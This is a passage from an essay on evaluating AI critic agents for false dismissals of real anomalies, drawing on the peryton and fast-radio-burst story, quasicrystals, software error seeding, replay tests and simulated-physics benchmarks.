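In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) finally traced the perytons to microwave ovens at the observatory. A new interference monitor showed that three perytons in January 2015 had each coincided with emission at 2.3 to 2.5 gigahertz, the range in which microwave ovens operate. The team ran the observatory's ovens with mugs of water inside, but two rounds of tests were inconclusive. On 17 March they tried stopping an oven by opening its door, and three perytons appeared exactly when they did so.

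The ovens could not have made the Lorimer burst. When it arrived, the dish blocked the path from the staff kitchen to the receiver. The path from the visitors' centre was clear, but the centre was closed at 5:50 in the morning, and its oven made perytons with dispersion measures of around 200. Before 2015 nobody could have refuted a critic who blamed the Lorimer burst on perytons. The tests then tied perytons to a specific cause, the ovens, and the evidence contradicted that cause for the Lorimer burst.

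The burst found at Arecibo turned out to repeat, which gave astronomers time to locate it with an interferometer. By 2017 they had traced it to a small galaxy more than 3 billion light years away, and Bailes thought this settled the matter.

#### What a planted burst would have tested

An organiser in 2006 could have planted a fast radio burst without imagining that such bursts existed. *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* (Lorimer, McLaughlin and Bailes, 2024) reports that the search that found the first one also picked up individual pulses from known pulsars. The organiser would only have needed to strengthen such a pulse and increase its dispersion measure. Planted bursts could have exposed the interference program's mistake and shown what stopping at 500 would miss.

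Injection tests at the time of the Lorimer burst could not have shown how astronomers would react to perytons, which nobody had yet recognised. Perytons later caused most of the doubt about the burst, so a test can also be unrepresentative because its planted artifacts are too familiar.

Astronomers now routinely plant synthetic bursts at CHIME, a Canadian radio telescope. *Debiasing the Observed Fast Radio Burst Population with the CHIME/FRB Selection Function* (2026) says that these bursts test the automatic search and classification but not the people who check the results. It assumes that those people's mistakes are minimal, and a blind injection test could measure them.

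### Quasicrystals

Doubts about quasicrystals rested more on theory. On 8 April 1982 Dan Shechtman fired electrons through a rapidly cooled aluminium-manganese alloy and saw sharp spots arranged with tenfold symmetry. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Discovery of Quasicrystals* (2011) explains why this seemed impossible. Sharp spots indicated an ordered solid, and crystallographers assumed that an ordered solid must repeat at regular intervals. A repeating pattern cannot have fivefold or tenfold symmetry, because any two parallel fivefold axes would imply further axes ever closer together. That proof is correct, but crystallographers were wrong to assume that order requires repetition.

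The ordinary explanation was twinning, in which several normal crystals grow together at angles and produce a misleading combined pattern. Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) reports that Shechtman checked for twinning by tracing every spot to the same grain and getting the whole pattern from an area 20 nanometres across, too small to contain several twins. Critics who still blamed twinning were making a specific claim that the data contradicted.

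Other doubts were fair. The grains had many imperfections and were too small for the more precise X-ray analysis. The material could have been a glass with some local order, or an ordinary crystal with a very large repeating unit. In 1987 a group in Japan made a stable alloy that grew into large, nearly perfect grains. An ordinary crystal would have needed hundreds of thousands of atoms in each repeating unit to produce the alloy's pattern. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate who had often said that quasicrystals did not exist, had proposed a crystal with about a thousand.

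Shechtman's pattern of spots was unfamiliar, but organisers could still have planted one like it. In the 1970s the mathematician Roger Penrose had designed tilings that never repeat. In 1982, before Shechtman published, the crystallographer Alan Mackay used one of these tilings to produce a pattern of spots with tenfold symmetry. Mackay had warned in 1981 that such a pattern "might go unrecognized if unexpected". Two physicists had also calculated a nearly identical pattern before they saw Shechtman's.

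Most crystallographers, however, would have had no reason to plant it as a genuine effect. If they had included it in a test, they would probably have registered "artifact" as the right answer. Organisers who hold the same theory as the critics will have the same blind spots, even if they can draw the signal accurately.

Neither case shows how often important anomalies cannot be described, because both are discoveries that scientists eventually accepted. An effect too strange for anyone to notice or pursue would not appear in the history.

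### Error seeding in software

The remaining premise is that results on planted cases say little about natural ones. Software engineers have tested a version of it for decades. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) describes a method that Mills introduced in 1972. One person secretly adds bugs to a program and another looks for them. If the tester finds $s$ of the $S$ planted bugs and $n$ natural ones, the estimated number of natural bugs is

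$$N = n \times \frac{S}{s}.$$

The formula assumes that planted and natural bugs are equally hard to find. Suppose a program contains 60 easy natural bugs and 90 hard ones, and the organisers plant 50 easy ones. The tester finds 80% of the easy bugs, planted or natural, and 13% of the hard ones.

| | Present | Found | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs, all easy | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Natural easy bugs | 60 | 48 | 12 |
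| Natural hard bugs | 90 | 12 | 78 |
| Estimate for all natural bugs | 75 | 60 | 15 |
| Truth for all natural bugs | 150 | 60 | 90 |

The organisers would conclude that 15 bugs were left when there were 90. They could not detect the error from their data, and planting 5,000 easy bugs would only make them more confident in the wrong estimate. The same arithmetic applies to a critic who accepts 80% of planted signals and 13% of the stranger natural effects. Reweighting the planted results by signal strength would not help, because the organisers planted no signals of the stranger kind.

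The method has failed in roughly this way in practice. The same spreadsheet paper reports that the method has successfully estimated the remaining easy errors but not the difficult ones, possibly because people tend to plant simple faults. Noise can also lead organisers to choose easy cases. In *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), about a third of runs included an accident even with no planted fault, so the researchers could use only faults with strong effects, and random testing found all of them.

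*Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends making every possible small change of certain types to a program, rather than only the changes someone thinks of. It argues that the number of undetected changes tracks the number of real defects left closely enough to rank testing tools. This assumes that tests which catch small faults also catch complicated ones. The equivalent assumption for critics would be that those who accept more planted signals also accept more unforeseen effects. That is plausible for a critic who dismisses nearly everything, but two fairly good critics could easily rank in one order on planted signals and the opposite order on unforeseen effects.

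### Replaying past discoveries

Organisers could give an AI critic the evidence for a real discovery from before it was confirmed, which would avoid the need to invent signals. For example, a critic could judge the Lorimer burst on the evidence available in 2010, including the perytons, artifacts that resembled it. But the model's training data probably includes the outcome.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested this on a language model with 20 billion parameters. The model had to pick which of two rival explanations reinterpreted the existing theory, first with the real names and then with every name replaced. It answered 12 times for each episode, and guessing would have scored 50%.

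| Episode | Original names | Replaced names |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinning | 100% | 50% |
| Two constructed cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 answers | 87% | 48% |

The paper concludes that the model seemed to be recalling answers rather than judging evidence, and that it still recognised relativity from the algebra. The two constructed cases complicate this conclusion, because the model's score fell even further on them, though it could hardly have remembered their outcomes. Replacing the names probably also made the cases harder to understand, so a low score on a disguised replay does not prove that the original score came from memory.

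A model is less likely to recognize a discovery made after its training ended. *InquiTree* finds that AI agents do worse on papers published after their training data ends. But a recent discovery may not have a settled answer yet, and fast radio bursts took ten years to get one. For older discoveries, *IdeaScientist* (2026) acknowledges that keeping later papers out of a model's search results is not enough, because the model may have learned their contents in training.

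Another approach is to train a model only on old text. *SciTBERT* (2026) presents models trained on scientific and technical writing up to the end of each year from 2013 to 2025. The earliest model's training text ends more than a year before the oven tests, but these models are built to represent text and fill in missing words, not to investigate claims. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks historical models for leaks by asking them about 2,344 events from before and after their cutoff dates. It notes that ignorance of later events is evidence against a leak only if the model can recall earlier ones. Even a model without leaks would differ from the debunker agent in use, and would probably be a much weaker critic.

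### Simulated worlds with altered laws

A simulated world can contain effects that nobody has read about, and its makers know what those effects are. *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026) describes NewtonBench, in which agents try to discover altered versions of physical laws in 12 areas of physics. Each area has 27 tasks, one for each combination of three levels of difficulty, three versions of the law and three levels of complexity in the surrounding system. A model judges whether the agent's formula is equivalent to the true one, and a program checks the formula's predictions on 5,000 new inputs.

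These benchmarks measure discovery and don't test whether models wrongly dismiss real effects. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) comes closest, finding that models generate better laws than they can reliably select. A model that discards the best of its own candidate laws has done something similar to a false dismissal, but it may have preferred another formula rather than mistaken the effect for an artifact.

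Organisers could test a debunker agent by giving it another agent's report of an anomaly in a simulated world and letting it run its own experiments there. Some worlds would have an altered physical law, while others would have normal laws but a faulty instrument. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) has part of this design, with one scene that follows normal physics and 14 that each change one law.

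The alterations may still be too conventional to represent unforeseen effects. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) criticizes similar benchmarks for typically changing the parameters of well-known laws and telling the agent which variables matter. Its own worlds use unusual force laws, but people chose those laws too.

A more basic problem is that genuine effects are far more common in these worlds than in real data. An agent that knows that 14 of 15 scenes have an altered law should accept an altered law on much weaker evidence than it would need to accept a change in the real law of gravity. A low false dismissal rate in the simulation would show that the agent can accept a strange conclusion when the evidence supports it, but not that it would do so with real data. A high rate would be more informative, because the agent would have dismissed genuine effects even though it had reason to expect them.

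### Planting new kinds of signal

Organisers can test whether results transfer from one kind of planted signal to another. They adjust the critic's instructions using several kinds, such as regular variations, single dips and slow changes, then test the critic on a kind they have never used before. If it dismisses signals of the new kind much more often than equally strong signals of the earlier kinds, that would show that the earlier result does not carry over.

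Results from the CHIME telescope suggest that whether findings carry over depends on how the planted signals differ from the unforeseen ones. *An Injection System for the CHIME/FRB Experiment* (2022) reports that, across about 85,000 planted bursts, the telescope's sensitivity depended strongly on a burst's width but not on its dispersion measure, which tends to increase with distance. A test that used only narrow bursts would therefore have correctly estimated sensitivity to more distant narrow bursts, but not to wide ones. According to *The FRB Population Revisited* (2026), the latest set of planted bursts is about 100 times larger, partly to cover bursts broadened by scattering. This evidence comes from an automatic search, and a critic who argues about causes may generalise better or worse.

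To judge whether results carry over to unforeseen effects, the number of kinds of planted signal matters more than the number of signals. If a critic does well on all five new kinds that the organisers try, they can say with 95% confidence only that it would do badly on fewer than 45% of kinds, by the same reasoning as for a critic who dismisses none of its planted signals. With 20 kinds, the limit falls to 14%. Organisers who can plant 100 signals would learn more about transfer from 20 kinds with five signals each than from five kinds with 20 each, although they would measure each kind less precisely.

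Even then, the limit applies only to the kinds of signal that the organisers tend to invent. They can widen the range by asking people outside the field to design some of the signals. For example, a mathematician interested in tilings had supplied the basis for a "forbidden" crystal pattern years before Shechtman saw one.
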